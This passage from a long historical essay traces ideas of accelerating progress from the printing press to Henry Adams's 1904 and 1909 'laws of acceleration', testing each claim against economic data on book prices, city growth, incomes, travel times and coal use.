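Book prices followed a similar course. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011), which draws on work by Jan Luiten van Zanden and the economic historian Gregory Clark, reports that they fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In the Netherlands they then took three hundred years to halve again. The annual rate of decline thus slowed from about 2.2% to about 0.2%. In England prices dropped by 75% by 1530, then settled at about a third of their level before Gutenberg and stayed there until the late eighteenth century.

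The English series has only 32 prices before 1450, for manuscripts that varied widely in size and quality. It also shows prices falling around 1350, possibly because paper was replacing parchment. AI Impacts therefore leaves open whether the press changed the price trend or continued a decline that paper had begun.

### Cities with a press and cities without

In 1474 the German monk Werner Rolewinck wrote that, thanks to printing, an "infinite number of works" had been translated into all languages and scattered among all nations. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*, a summary of Dittmar's research, opens with this quotation. Rolewinck's claim was premature, since about 72% of the books Europeans printed before 1501 were in Latin, and 40 of the continent's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500.

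This uneven spread let Dittmar compare the 205 cities that had a press by 1500 with those that did not. Nobody has income figures for that many cities, so he used population. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, who generally went where they could earn a living.

Cities that adopted the printing press in the late fifteenth century grew by about 20 percentage points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600. Before 1500 they had grown no faster than the rest. But printers may have picked cities that were about to flourish anyway, so Dittmar looked for something that affected which cities got a press but didn't affect their growth in any other way. He chose distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked.

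1. Casting type required a secret alloy of lead, tin and antimony. Almost all early printers were Germans who had learned the craft in Mainz, or from someone who had.
2. Travel was expensive, and a printer who found a profitable town had little reason to move on. Towns near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early.
3. Distance from Mainz did not predict how fast a city grew between 1400 and 1500, how large it was in 1500, or whether it had a university in 1450.
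4. After 1500, cities nearer Mainz grew faster. If distance mattered only because of the press, the extra growth measures what the press did.

This method gives an effect of 78 percentage points over the century. Dittmar repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. He concludes that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century.

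The evidence that presses helped some cities is good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The statistical margin around the 78 points runs from about 1 to more than 200. The result also depends heavily on seaports. Of the 202 cities Dittmar could follow from 1300 to 1800, only 16 were ports with an early press, and the estimated effect on them is a quadrupling. Among the 157 cities without a port, the advantage was about 10%, which could easily be due to chance. Dittmar's explanation is that printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping were most useful to merchants who traded by sea. That is reasonable, but 16 cities is a small sample for a conclusion about Europe.

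The advantage did not keep growing at its early rate either. By 1800 the unadjusted gap between the two groups had shrunk to 7 points, or about 35% after adjustment for size, location and other differences. In the Netherlands, early printing cities grew more slowly than the others. The estimate of printing's share in all city growth holds only if cities with presses did not draw people away from cities without them. To the extent that they did, Europe as a whole gained less than the comparison suggests.

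### Incomes from 1300 to 1700

Dittmar himself starts from the puzzle that economists have found no effect of the printing press on national income or productivity. There is no visible effect on wages either. Baten and van Zanden report in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* that real wages fell in most European countries after the late Middle Ages, most steeply in Italy and Spain. Wages returned to their late medieval level by the early eighteenth century only in Britain and the Netherlands, where they then fell somewhat.

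The late Middle Ages set a high standard, because the Black Death of 1348 had killed so many people that the survivors had more land each and could demand better pay. Estimates of output per head go back further. The British economic historian Stephen Broadberry has brought together reconstructions for several countries, in dollars of constant value. Rounded to the nearest hundred, they are:

| | 1300 | 1450 | 1650 | 1700 |
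|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 800 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Holland | 900 (in 1348) | 1,400 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Northern and central Italy | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 1,400 |

Scholars build such figures from scattered records of harvests, wages and rents, so small differences mean little, but the larger movements are clearer. England's gain before 1450 came mostly after the plague, and the next came after 1650. Italy, which had more printing cities than any other country in 1500 and led Europe in making spectacles, was poorer in 1700 than in 1450.

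From about 1450 to 1650, book production grew much faster than income. It rose from 17.6 million books in the fifteenth century to 532 million in the seventeenth, a factor of about 30. That is growth of 1.7% a year over 200 years, with a doubling time of 41 years. Population grew by perhaps 0.2% a year, so the number of books per person rose by about 1.5% a year, or roughly twentyfold over the whole period. Income per person grew fastest in Holland, at about 0.2% a year, which raised it by half over the same two centuries. It hardly grew in England, and in Italy it shrank by about 0.1% a year.

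### Why more books did not mean more income

Books were a tiny part of the economy. In the sixteenth century western Europe produced only about one new book a year for every thirty people, and most other output was food, cloth and shelter. If people in 1450 spent a thousandth of their income on books, then thirty times as many books, valued at 1450 prices, would add 2.9% to total output over two centuries. That is about 0.014% a year, too little for any reconstruction of early modern income to detect.

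Population growth also held wages down, because more people had to live off much the same land. Baten and van Zanden find that countries with more farmland per farm worker had better wage growth. Rising inequality probably explains some of the gap between falling wages and steadier output per head, since landowners and merchants could prosper while labourers did not.

Printing may have done some economic damage. Protestants spread the Reformation with printed pamphlets, and Dittmar notes that the religious wars that followed emptied flourishing cities in Germany and the Netherlands. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), German presses produced about 80% less.

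Ramus, Campanella and their contemporaries were scholars, and they had seen change speed up sharply in the world of books. If they made a mistake, it was to assume that the rest of life was changing as fast. A farm labourer in 1600 might have noticed mainly that his wages bought less bread than his great-grandfather's had.

### The case for delayed effects

The press may have mattered most through its effect on science, long after 1600. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing let scholars compare and combine works that had previously been in different libraries. In 1563 the future astronomer Tycho Brahe, then sixteen, watched a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn and compared its date with the predictions in two sets of printed tables. The older set was wrong by about a month, and the newer one, based on Copernicus's work, by several days. Tycho spent much of his life making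 better observations, and Kepler used them to work out how the planets move. Eyeglasses also contributed to science, because the spectacle trade supplied the skills and the lenses for the telescope.

Some statistical evidence supports a delay. Baten and van Zanden use the number of titles published per head as a measure of advanced literacy, and find that countries with more titles per head in one half-century tended to have better wage growth in the next. The pattern also extends beyond Europe. In the late eighteenth century, Britain published 198 titles a year per million people, the United States 141, Japan almost 7 and China about 3, and countries with more titles per head generally grew faster between 1820 and 1913.

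Richer people buy more books, so book production could be a sign of a promising economy instead of a cause. Baten and van Zanden try to deal with this by using even earlier book production and literacy to predict later growth, but those could also be signs of a promising economy. The ranking also doesn't match the timing of industrialisation very well. The Netherlands published 538 titles per million people, far more than Britain, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

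Counting titles also gives a sermon the same weight as a treatise on mechanics, and much of what early presses printed was religious. Dittmar thinks print probably did little to spread industrial techniques, which travelled mainly with skilled workers. Printing itself is an example, since the first known printed account of how to cast type appeared only in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg began.

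The Industrial Revolution began more than three hundred years after Gutenberg's press. In that time Europe also acquired overseas empires, new financial institutions and a coal industry, any of which could explain part of the later growth. China had printed books for centuries before Gutenberg but did not industrialise before Europe, so printing alone cannot have been enough. It may still have been necessary, since modern science is hard to imagine without cheap books, but nobody has found a way to measure how much less Europe would have grown without them.

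## From rivalry with the ancients to a theory of accelerating progress, 1620 to 1795

The English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon, in *Novum Organum* (1620), turned the boast about modern inventions into a forecast. He wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had "changed the whole face and state of things throughout the world" by transforming learning, war and sea travel. Campanella's captain had attributed these inventions to the movements of the planets. Bacon thought no star, empire or sect had influenced human affairs more than the inventions had.

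People had mostly made such discoveries by accident, and Bacon reasoned that they would make far more if they searched methodically. He told his readers to expect more and better inventions, at shorter intervals, in a Latin sentence that the German historian Reinhart Koselleck (2004) quotes in *Futures Past*. He granted that the inventions still hidden would turn up over the centuries anyway, but he thought his method could bring them "speedily, suddenly and all at once", in the modernised English of *Reasons for Hope and Objection Preemption*, a LessWrong post. He thought printing showed how much time people had wasted, since nothing in it was hard to understand once someone had thought of it.

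Among the writers discussed so far, Bacon is the first to predict that people would speed up invention by their own efforts. But he predicted a single change, from chance to method, and doesn't seem to have expected the growth rate to keep rising after that. He thought that with a large enough collection of observations, people could complete the investigation of nature in a few years.

He also had an answer to the objection that knowledge had grown slowly until then. Every past mistake, he wrote, was a reason for hope, because people could now avoid it. This is reasonable up to a point, but a forecaster who argues this way can find encouragement in any record, because even slow progress counts as evidence that there is room for improvement.

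### The old age of the world

Many educated people in Bacon's England believed that the world was wearing out. In *The Fall of Man* (1616), Godfrey Goodman, a royal chaplain who later became a bishop, wrote of weakening elements, decaying heavens and a general imperfection in "this last old and cold age of the world". He compared past times with his own to show that the whole human species was declining daily.

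George Hakewill, another clergyman, replied in 1627 with a long book against this "pretended decay". He denied that people had become smaller, weaker, shorter-lived, less clever or more wicked than their ancestors. But he thought learning rose and fell in a kind of circle, and in the same book he set out to prove that the world would end. Bacon also placed his own age near the end of history. He quoted Daniel's prophecy that in the last days many people would travel and knowledge would increase, and thought the voyages and discoveries of his time were fulfilling it.

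### The quarrel of the ancients and moderns

In January 1687 Charles Perrault, now better known for his version of Cinderella, set off the quarrel of the ancients and moderns by presenting the French Academy with a poem that ranked the age of Louis XIV with that of the emperor Augustus. According to the historian Lynn Hunt in *Modernity and History*, defenders of the ancients held that writers did best to imitate classical models, while the moderns thought that new knowledge allowed living writers to surpass them. The two sides also disagreed about whether only professionals or a wider public that included women should judge literature.

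By then "modern" had become a fashionable word. Hunt counts 46 English books with "modern" in the title from 1598 to 1650 and 562 from 1650 to 1700, although the total number of books published less than doubled.

Perrault was sure that his contemporaries had overtaken the ancients, but he also thought that progress was nearly over. In 1688 he wrote that his century had in a sense reached the summit of perfection. Progress had been barely noticeable for some years, he thought, just as the days seem to stop getting longer near the solstice. The comparison implies that a decline would follow, but he did not dwell on this. He was pleased to think that his generation probably had little reason to envy later ones.

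Bernard de Fontenelle, who took the same side, argued in 1688 that poetry and eloquence need only a few ideas, so people can perfect them quickly. But physics, medicine and mathematics, he wrote, need an endless number of ideas and depend on exact reasoning, which improves extremely slowly. He concluded that the sciences would keep advancing forever and that the last scientists would naturally be the best.

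Bury argues in *The Idea of Progress* that people have the idea of progress only once they expect civilisation to keep advancing indefinitely. By that definition, Perrault lacked the idea, and Fontenelle had it at least for the sciences. Neither believed that progress was accelerating. Perrault thought it was slowing down, and Fontenelle thought it was endless but slow.

### How one discovery leads to others

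Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later finance minister of France, was 23 when he lectured at the Sorbonne in 1750 on the successive advances of the human mind. He said that humanity always moves towards greater perfection, though slowly, and, in a passage Hunt quotes, urged time to unfold its "swift wings". Neither this lecture nor his sketch of a universal history appeared in print until 1808–1811, long after his death, so his ideas spread mainly through his friends.

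The most important of these friends was the marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and secretary of the Academy of Sciences, who published a life of Turgot in 1786. Condorcet gave the theory its fullest form in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in 1795. He wrote the book in hiding, after the revolutionary Convention ordered his arrest, and died in a prison cell in March 1794.

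Together, the two men's writings describe a process that keeps itself going:

1. People store what they discover. Turgot thought that speech and writing turned each person's ideas into a common treasure, which every generation inherits and adds to.
2. Printing protects the store. Le Roy had feared that invaders would burn Europe's libraries. Condorcet thought that so many copies of books now existed, in so many places, that one free corner of the earth with a printing press would be enough to keep knowledge alive.
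3. Discoveries supply tools and methods for further discoveries. Better instruments allow finer observations, and a general principle can replace a mass of separate facts. Work that once required a genius then becomes something that schools can teach. Condorcet claimed that a young man leaving school in his day knew more mathematics than Newton had ever learned or discovered.
4. Education adds discoverers. Turgot compared genius to gold in a mine, where more ore yields more metal. Condorcet expected that schooling for everyone, in every nation, would uncover talent that poverty had wasted, and would supply many more observers for sciences such as botany that depend on them.
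5. The new discoverers add to the store, and the process repeats.

In Condorcet's theory, progress itself makes later progress faster. The progress of the sciences improves teaching, he wrote, and better teaching "accelerates in its turn that of the sciences". Luther had credited the speed of events to God and Campanella's captain had credited it to the planets, while Bacon had hoped that a new method would bring it about.

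He wrote that progress might be "more or less rapid" but would never go backwards, and that it had "no other limit than the duration of the globe". He did not predict a break in human affairs or name a date when the pace would become overwhelming. His theory therefore includes the feedback that many singularity forecasts rely on, but does not reach their conclusion.

### What the theory left open

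The loop is plausible, and modern models in which existing ideas help produce new ones work in much the same way. But it implies only that r in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, which measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more, is above zero. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and Condorcet had no way to estimate r.

Education can raise the rate for a while. A country that goes from schooling one child in ten to schooling all of them has ten times as many potential discoverers. After that, the country can add more only by having more people or teaching them better.

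Condorcet distinguished two meanings of "indefinite" improvement. Average lifespan, for example, might rise forever towards a limit it never reached, or it might eventually exceed any given number of years. He admitted that he did not know which would happen.

The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus objected in 1798 that a limit can exist even if nobody knows where it is. His example was the breeders in Leicestershire who wanted sheep with small heads and legs. Nobody could say how small the heads and legs would become, but they would never vanish. Condorcet was right that people would live longer. French life expectancy at birth was under 30 years when he wrote, and it is now over 80. But Malthus's objection still applies to anyone who assumes a trend will continue forever because no limit is in sight.

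Bury raises a similar doubt about knowledge. He argues that we can't use four centuries of successful science to predict the next four hundred or four thousand centuries of it. Scientists might run out of ways to improve their instruments long before they run out of things to discover.

Some of Condorcet's contemporaries also doubted that progress would last. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson traced the slow rise of nations from "rude" to "polished", then devoted the last two parts of his book to decline, corruption and political slavery. He worried that the desire for profit would stifle the love of perfection. John Millar, another Scot, wrote in 1779 that accidental causes could accelerate or retard a country's advance. He was comparing countries, however, and did not propose a law of acceleration for humanity as a whole.

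### Koselleck on the end of the world

Koselleck's explanation of how Europeans came to expect acceleration starts with the Last Judgment. Luther had taken the rush of events in the 1520s as a sign that God was shortening the last days. On 10 May 1793 the revolutionary leader Maximilien Robespierre said in a speech that the progress of human reason had prepared the Revolution, and that his listeners now had a special duty to hasten it. For Koselleck, these remarks mark the beginning and end of a great change, from Luther's belief that God was hurrying the world towards its end to Robespierre's wish for people to hurry it towards freedom and happiness.

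In between, by this account, the expectation that the world would end gradually came to influence politics less. Scholars kept moving the date later, and Bodin thought the world might last 50,000 years. Many people had taken the wars of religion for a sign of the Last Judgment, but the wars ended in exhaustion and treaties. Rulers also suppressed prophecies, and in Tudor England a prophet who disobeyed could expect life in prison. By about 1650, prophecies moved people to political action less easily.

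Koselleck describes the result with two terms, the "space of experience", which is what people know from their own and others' pasts, and the "horizon of expectation", which is what they think may come. Two hundred years ago, peasants still made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe. Although their harvests varied, their children learned the same skills they had, so they expected roughly what earlier generations had known. Any hope of something entirely different concerned the next world, and no experience in this one could disprove it. If a prophet predicted the year the world would end and the year passed without incident, another prophet could name a new one.

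On this view, people began in about 1750 to expect a future unlike anything they had experienced. The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing described a type of visionary who "cannot wait for the future" and wants to speed it up, because he has nothing to gain from improvements that come after his death. Turgot had a chance to speed up progress when he became finance minister in 1774. He freed the grain trade and abolished most of the guilds, but the king dismissed him in 1776 and his successors undid much of his work.

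In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant ended his essay on perpetual peace with the hope that equal advances would take shorter and shorter periods. If he meant equal absolute gains, steady exponential growth would fulfil this hope. A quantity that doubles every 35 years takes 35 years to rise from 100 to 200, about 20 years to rise from 200 to 300, and about 15 to rise from 300 to 400. If he meant equal percentage gains, the growth rate itself would have to rise, but he did not say which he meant.

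### Whose experience was it?

Historians have disputed Koselleck's dates. The philosopher Odo Marquard joked that historians of concepts always end up at 1750 (quoted in Jung 2010, *Das Neue der Neuzeit ist ihre Zeit*).

A more serious objection concerns the German word *Geschichte*. According to Koselleck, in the late eighteenth century it went from meaning a number of separate histories to meaning history as a whole, a single process with a force of its own. He took this as a sign that people had begun to experience time differently. The historian Jan Marco Sawilla replied that the French word *histoire* already had the collective meaning in the last decades of the seventeenth century, and that few people thought of history as an independent force until well into the nineteenth. If the collective meaning appeared more than a century before the idea of an independent force became common,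 the word is weak evidence for a turning point around 1750.

Koselleck dated acceleration later than the time when people's expectations diverged from their experience. Schmieder (2020), in *Sozialtheoretische und begriffsgeschichtliche Aspekte des Problems der Beschleunigung der Geschichte*, notes that Koselleck reserved the term for the period that began around 1800 with the political and industrial revolutions. Consolati (2023), in *Technology, Accelerated History, and the Plurality of Historical Times*, quotes him as writing that acceleration began to become a general experience only after those revolutions. So by his account, Enlightenment writers expected acceleration before most people could have felt it.

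He also drew mostly on philosophers, statesmen and professors. He claimed that after the French Revolution the collision of old and new became part of everyday life, and the historian Dieter Langewiesche asked whose everyday life he meant. Stefanie Stockhorst, a literary scholar, argues that people in the eighteenth century had no uniform experience of speeding up, and that they noticed instead how many different ways of dealing with time existed side by side. Jung concludes that the thesis holds for a number of learned debates but not for modern people in general. That seems right, because a change in what philosophers wrote is poor evidence of how peasants experienced time.

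Religious expectation also persisted alongside the worldly kind. Condorcet named three apostles of limitless human improvement: Turgot, the Welsh minister Richard Price and the English chemist Joseph Priestley. Priestley, who was also a minister, believed both in endless improvement and that Christ's return was approaching. In 1794 he preached that the upheavals in Europe were fulfilling biblical prophecies about the last days.

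Koselleck's account is also weak on what caused the acceleration. He attributed it to technology and industry, which Schmieder considers inadequate without a theory of capitalism. Hunt finds the explanation nearly circular, because it defines modernity by acceleration and then treats modernity as the cause. She also doubts that how fast time seems to pass reveals much about the pace of events. In experiments, unfamiliar and complicated tasks make time seem to pass more slowly, and the early French Revolution seems to have had that effect. A Paris newspaper described one week of July 1789 as "a week that was for us six centuries".

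### Growth in the lifetimes of Turgot and Condorcet

Turgot lived from 1727 to 1781 and Condorcet from 1743 to 1794. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates imply that French output per head grew by about 0.2% a year between 1700 and 1820, or only about a tenth in either man's lifetime. Leonardo Ridolfi and Alessandro Nuvolari, who reconstructed French output per head from 1280 to 1850, also found long-run stability, with a very gradual acceleration towards modern growth. Many labourers probably became poorer. In the 1930s the historian Ernest Labrousse estimated that prices rose by about 60% between the 1730s and the late 1780s, while wages rose by little more than 20%.

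Neither man based his argument on incomes. Condorcet took his best examples from mathematics and astronomy, which he knew at first hand. But even book production, which was important to his theory, was growing far more slowly than it had in the first century of printing.

Britain's growth rate did rise. Broadberry's reconstruction puts output per head at about 1,560 dollars in 1700, 1,710 in 1750 and 2,080 in 1800, so it grew by just under 0.2% a year in the first half of the century and just under 0.4% in the second. In northern and central Italy, output per head fell from about 1,400 dollars in 1750 to 1,240 in 1800. The British rise is accelerating progress in the strict sense, and it began at about the time of Turgot's lecture, but nobody then had the statistics to detect it. At 0.4% a year, output per head takes about 175 years to double. During Condorcet's lifetime (1743 to 1794), it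 rose in Britain by about a fifth.

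## Steam, the telegraph and Henry Adams's law of acceleration, 1800 to 1910

In Condorcet's lifetime British incomes rose too slowly for anyone to notice, but a century later the change was hard to miss. Railway passengers in Britain made nearly 70 million journeys in 1850 and more than a billion in 1900, so by then, as Koselleck held, scholars were no longer the only people who saw things speeding up.

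### Engels, Michelet and Siemens on the pace of change

Malthus had argued that population tends to grow by doubling (1, 2, 4, 8) while food supply grows only by addition (1, 2, 3, 4). Friedrich Engels, a German mill owner's son working in Manchester, replied in *Outlines of a Critique* (1844) that Malthus had left out science. Population grows in proportion to the size of the last generation, he wrote, and science "advances in proportion to the knowledge bequeathed to it by the previous generation", so both grow geometrically.

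In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, this rule sets r at 1, so growth is exponential. Engels said that science grows "at least" as fast as population, but his argument required only that science keep pace, and he did not claim that the rate of growth was rising. His evidence was thin. He named two chemists who had improved farming, Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig, and repeated a claim that Britain could, within ten years, grow enough corn for six times its population. By 1900 Britain imported most of its wheat, and technology had helped to feed the larger population largely through the railways and steamships that brought grain from overseas.

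The French historian Jules Michelet came closer to claiming acceleration. He wrote in an 1872 preface to his history of the nineteenth century that the pace of time had completely changed and that hardly anyone had remarked on it. He said that in one lifetime of 72 years he had seen two great revolutions, one in land ownership and one in industry, which in earlier times might have come two thousand years apart. Taken literally, this means history was moving about 28 times as fast as before. Ramus and Campanella had made the same kind of comparison three centuries earlier. Michelet's version rests on two events that he selected himself.

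In 1886 the German inventor and industrialist Werner von Siemens told a meeting of scientists and doctors in Berlin that he had found a law by which civilisation was developing with constant acceleration. He said that stages of development that had once taken centuries, and had still taken decades at the start of his own era, now took years. If each stage brings the same percentage gain, this is accelerating progress in the strict sense. But Siemens did not define a stage, so nobody can check how long one took. He did have good reason to be impressed, because his family's firms had built a telegraph line from London towards India, and at its opening in 1870 a message reached Calcutta in 28 minutes.

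Other praise of the age was more modest. In *The Progress of Science*, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley (1887) wrote that the previous fifty years had reduced the obstacles of time and space to an extent "unknown to former ages". Like Bodin, he compared his age's level of achievement with that of earlier ages, not its rate of progress.

### How much faster people and messages travelled

Travel times from London to Edinburgh, about 400 miles by road, show when travel sped up and when the gains slowed. The times are approximate, and the 1754 figure includes nights at inns.

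| Date | Journey time | Average yearly rise in speed since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1754, by coach | 10 days | |
| 1836, by mail coach | 45 hours | 2% |
| 1850, by train | 12 hours | 10% |
| 1900, by train | 8½ hours | 0.7% |

When railways replaced coaches, travel speeds began rising five times as quickly as before, but later rose more slowly than they had in the coaching age. Better roads and frequent changes of horses had made the journey five times as fast before any train ran on the route. Growth in book production had followed a similar course after Gutenberg.

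Ocean travel improved more evenly. Sailing packets took about five weeks to cross from Britain to New York. The *Great Western* steamed across in about 15 days in 1838, and the *Mauretania* took less than four and a half in 1909. From 1838 to 1909, speed grew by about 1.8% a year.

Messages sped up far more. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. A letter from Britain to India took between five and eight months in the 1830s, going round the Cape of Good Hope, and between 30 and 45 days in the 1850s, going by train, steamer and overland through Egypt. In the 1870s a telegram took about five hours. The telegraph cut the 1850s time by a factor of well over a hundred, and nobody in 1600 had experienced a comparable change.

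Such figures can mislead because speed is distance divided by time, so it grows without limit as the time approaches zero, even when there is little time left to save. Cutting the delay from 35 days to five hours changed how merchants and governments worked. A further cut to one second multiplies the speed by 18,000 but saves less than five hours.

### British output under the older and newer estimates

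Economic historians disagree about how fast Britain grew during the Industrial Revolution. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard estimates in 1962. Nicholas Crafts revised them sharply downwards in 1985, mainly because he gave less weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was at first a small part of the economy. The table gives average yearly growth in income per head.

| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
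|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% | 0.17% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

On the older figures, income per head doubled between 1760 and 1830. On the revised figures it rose by only a quarter, which a family might not have noticed over two generations. Both sets of figures still show growth accelerating during the Industrial Revolution, with the rate roughly tripling from one period to the next.

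Broadberry's more recent reconstruction, which shows growth in output per head already rising before 1800, implies a rate of about 0.7% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. Maddison's figures give about 1% from 1870 to 1913. Output per head would have taken more than 350 years to double at the early eighteenth-century rate, and about 70 years at the late nineteenth-century rate. Michelet and Siemens were therefore right that something had sped up, but the growth rate took a century and a half to rise about fivefold.

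Many workers had to wait for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause" because it came just before Engels described the poverty of Manchester. After 1840, real wages rose faster than output per worker.

### Adams's law of 1904

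Henry Adams, a great-grandson of the second American president, was born in 1838. Before he was six, he recalled, he had seen four impossibilities become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 the new dynamos led him to anticipate "infinite costless energy within a generation", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*

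He tried to turn such impressions into a law in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoirs, where he refers to himself as "he". The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Society in the nineteenth century agreed to measure its progress by its output of coal.
2. The power that the world obtained from coal doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900.
3. Other kinds of progress can borrow the same ten-year figure. Adams applied it to the temperatures that industry could reach, for which he admitted that he had no data.
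4. Before about 1820 the statistics run out, so theory "may assume what it likes". Adams suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, then extended the same rate back to 1400.
5. The law will not relax to suit human convenience. At the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth.

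Doubling every ten years is exponential growth at a constant rate of about 7% a year. Adams's law describes acceleration in the strict sense only because the doubling time falls from 25 or 50 years to ten. The ten-year figure is based on measurements, but Adams made up the earlier one.

He also offered a second formula, in which the force of each century is the square of the force of the century before. This gives much faster, doubly exponential growth. If force rose a thousandfold in the nineteenth century, it would rise a millionfold in the twentieth, so the average doubling time would drop from ten years to five. Adams said he had picked the formula because it was simple and convenient, and that "any other formula would do as well".

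Adams's one attempt at a check was circular. He started with the 30,000 steam horsepower available to anyone crossing the Atlantic in 1905, halved it for every ten years he went back, and reached 234 horsepower for 1835, "which was accuracy enough for his purposes". He did not compare the answer with a real ship. The engines of the *Great Western* delivered about 750 horsepower in 1838, when his rule gives about 290, so he was low by a factor of about two and a half.

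### Coal after 1900

According to estimates by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, the heat in the coal burned worldwide rose sixteenfold between 1840 and 1900, which is a doubling every 15 years rather than every ten, as Adams's rule requires. But Adams was counting useful power, and he believed that a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much of it in 1900 as in 1840. If it yielded four times as much, useful power rose 64-fold, or six doublings in 60 years, which matches his rule for the period he took it from.

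In the table, the level in 1900 is 1. The third column assumes that efficiency went on quadrupling every 60 years.

| Year | Heat from coal | Useful power from coal | Adams's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1870 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| 1900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1910 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1920 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1950 | 2.2 | 7 | 32 |
| 2000 | 4.8 | 48 | 1,024 |

Adams wrote that he was hardly attracted by the prospect of waiting another ten years for a seventh doubling. The seventh came roughly on time, in 1910, but the eighth did not. The rule's predictions were too high by a factor of more than four by 1950 and more than twenty by 2000, even on the generous assumption about efficiency.

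Total energy use may be a fairer test of Adams's rule than coal use, because oil, gas, hydroelectricity and nuclear power took over part of coal's work, and Adams arguably cared about energy in general. World energy use from all sources, including firewood, grew about tenfold in the twentieth century, or a little over three doublings, but his rule requires ten.

The economist William Stanley Jevons had already seen the problem with such projections in *The Coal Question* (1865). Like Adams, he treated coal as central, calling it the "mainspring of modern material civilization". He calculated that if British coal output kept growing by about 3.5% a year, it would rise from some 84 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961, and concluded that growth would have to slow. Output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons and was about 190 million in 1961.

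Adams knew of such warnings. He complained that two generations had grown old believing that a stationary period would follow the explosion of new power. He thought the discovery of radium had proved them wrong by showing that energy was inexhaustible. Physicists did later learn to release energy from atoms, but even an inexhaustible supply would not guarantee that people will double their use of energy every decade.

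### One measure for all progress

Coal use grew unusually fast because it started from so little. In 1800 the world got nearly all its heat from wood and other plant matter. Over the next century, heat from coal rose about sixtyfold, while the world's total energy use only doubled and British output per head slightly more than doubled. Adams said that the forces at society's disposal had increased a thousand times or more over the same period. A law of history based on total energy use or output per head would have had a doubling time of nearly a century.

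He would have been just as wrong in the other direction if he had chosen a different technology. Anarchists were throwing bombs in Paris in Adams's time, and he remarked, half joking, that if the rates of progress held, bombs would double in force and number every ten years. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb equal to about 50 million tons of TNT, and nobody has exploded a larger one since. Even if the largest bomb of 1905 had been equal to one ton, that is more than 25 doublings in 56 years.

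Technologies attract attention when they grow fast, so a person who picks one to represent progress as a whole will usually overestimate the overall rate. Kurzweil later did something similar with computing. Adams also proposed another measure, the number of minds pursuing new forces. He guessed that it had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, but he did not try to count them.

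### The phases of 1909

Adams tried again in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams 1919). He borrowed the idea of phases from the American physicist Willard Gibbs, who had worked out the conditions under which a substance can exist as a solid, a liquid or a gas. Adams treated human thought as a substance. He argued that thought would accelerate until it reached a critical point and passed abruptly into a new phase, like water turning into steam.

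Adams first looked for a curve in astronomy. The comet of 1843 fell towards the sun, swung round it within hours and flew back the way it had come. If the progress of thought followed the same path, humanity was already past the turning point and would slow down noticeably in about fifty years. Adams rejected the comparison because the comet accelerated much more slowly than society, though the comet's path would have been a better forecast for coal than the curve he chose instead.

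That curve came from electricity, or at least from what he called its "usual" law of squares. The average motion of each phase would be the square of the motion in the phase before, and each phase would last only the square root of the previous one's length. He knew, or thought he knew, the length of one phase. The Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo, Newton and the steam engine, had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The rest followed by arithmetic:

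- The Religious Phase before it had lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years.
- The Electric Phase after it would last √300, or about 17½ years, until 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or about four years, and would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

Adams then allowed for a physicist who wanted to extend the Mechanical Phase by a century, to 2000, making it 400 years long. The Electric Phase would then last √400, or 20 years, until 2020, and the Ethereal Phase √20, or about four and a half years, which gives his date of about 2025. He called the difference negligible, which is true of the length of the last phase, but the date moves by more than a hundred years.

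Adams left open what would happen at the end. Thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, or, if people gained control of cosmic forces, the consequences might be as surprising as a worm changing into a butterfly. He presented the exercise as a guess, "merely for the amusement of guessing", and invited physicists to supply better values.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity movement, which seems fair. But they combine two separate passages when they say he expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Adams used the phrase for the twentieth century as a whole. He had given the Mechanical Phase a value of 1,296, so the next value was 1,296 squared, or about 1.7 million, which he treated as practically infinite. The year 2025 appears three pages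 later, as the end of the Ethereal Phase in his alternative version.

### What happened in 1921 and 2025

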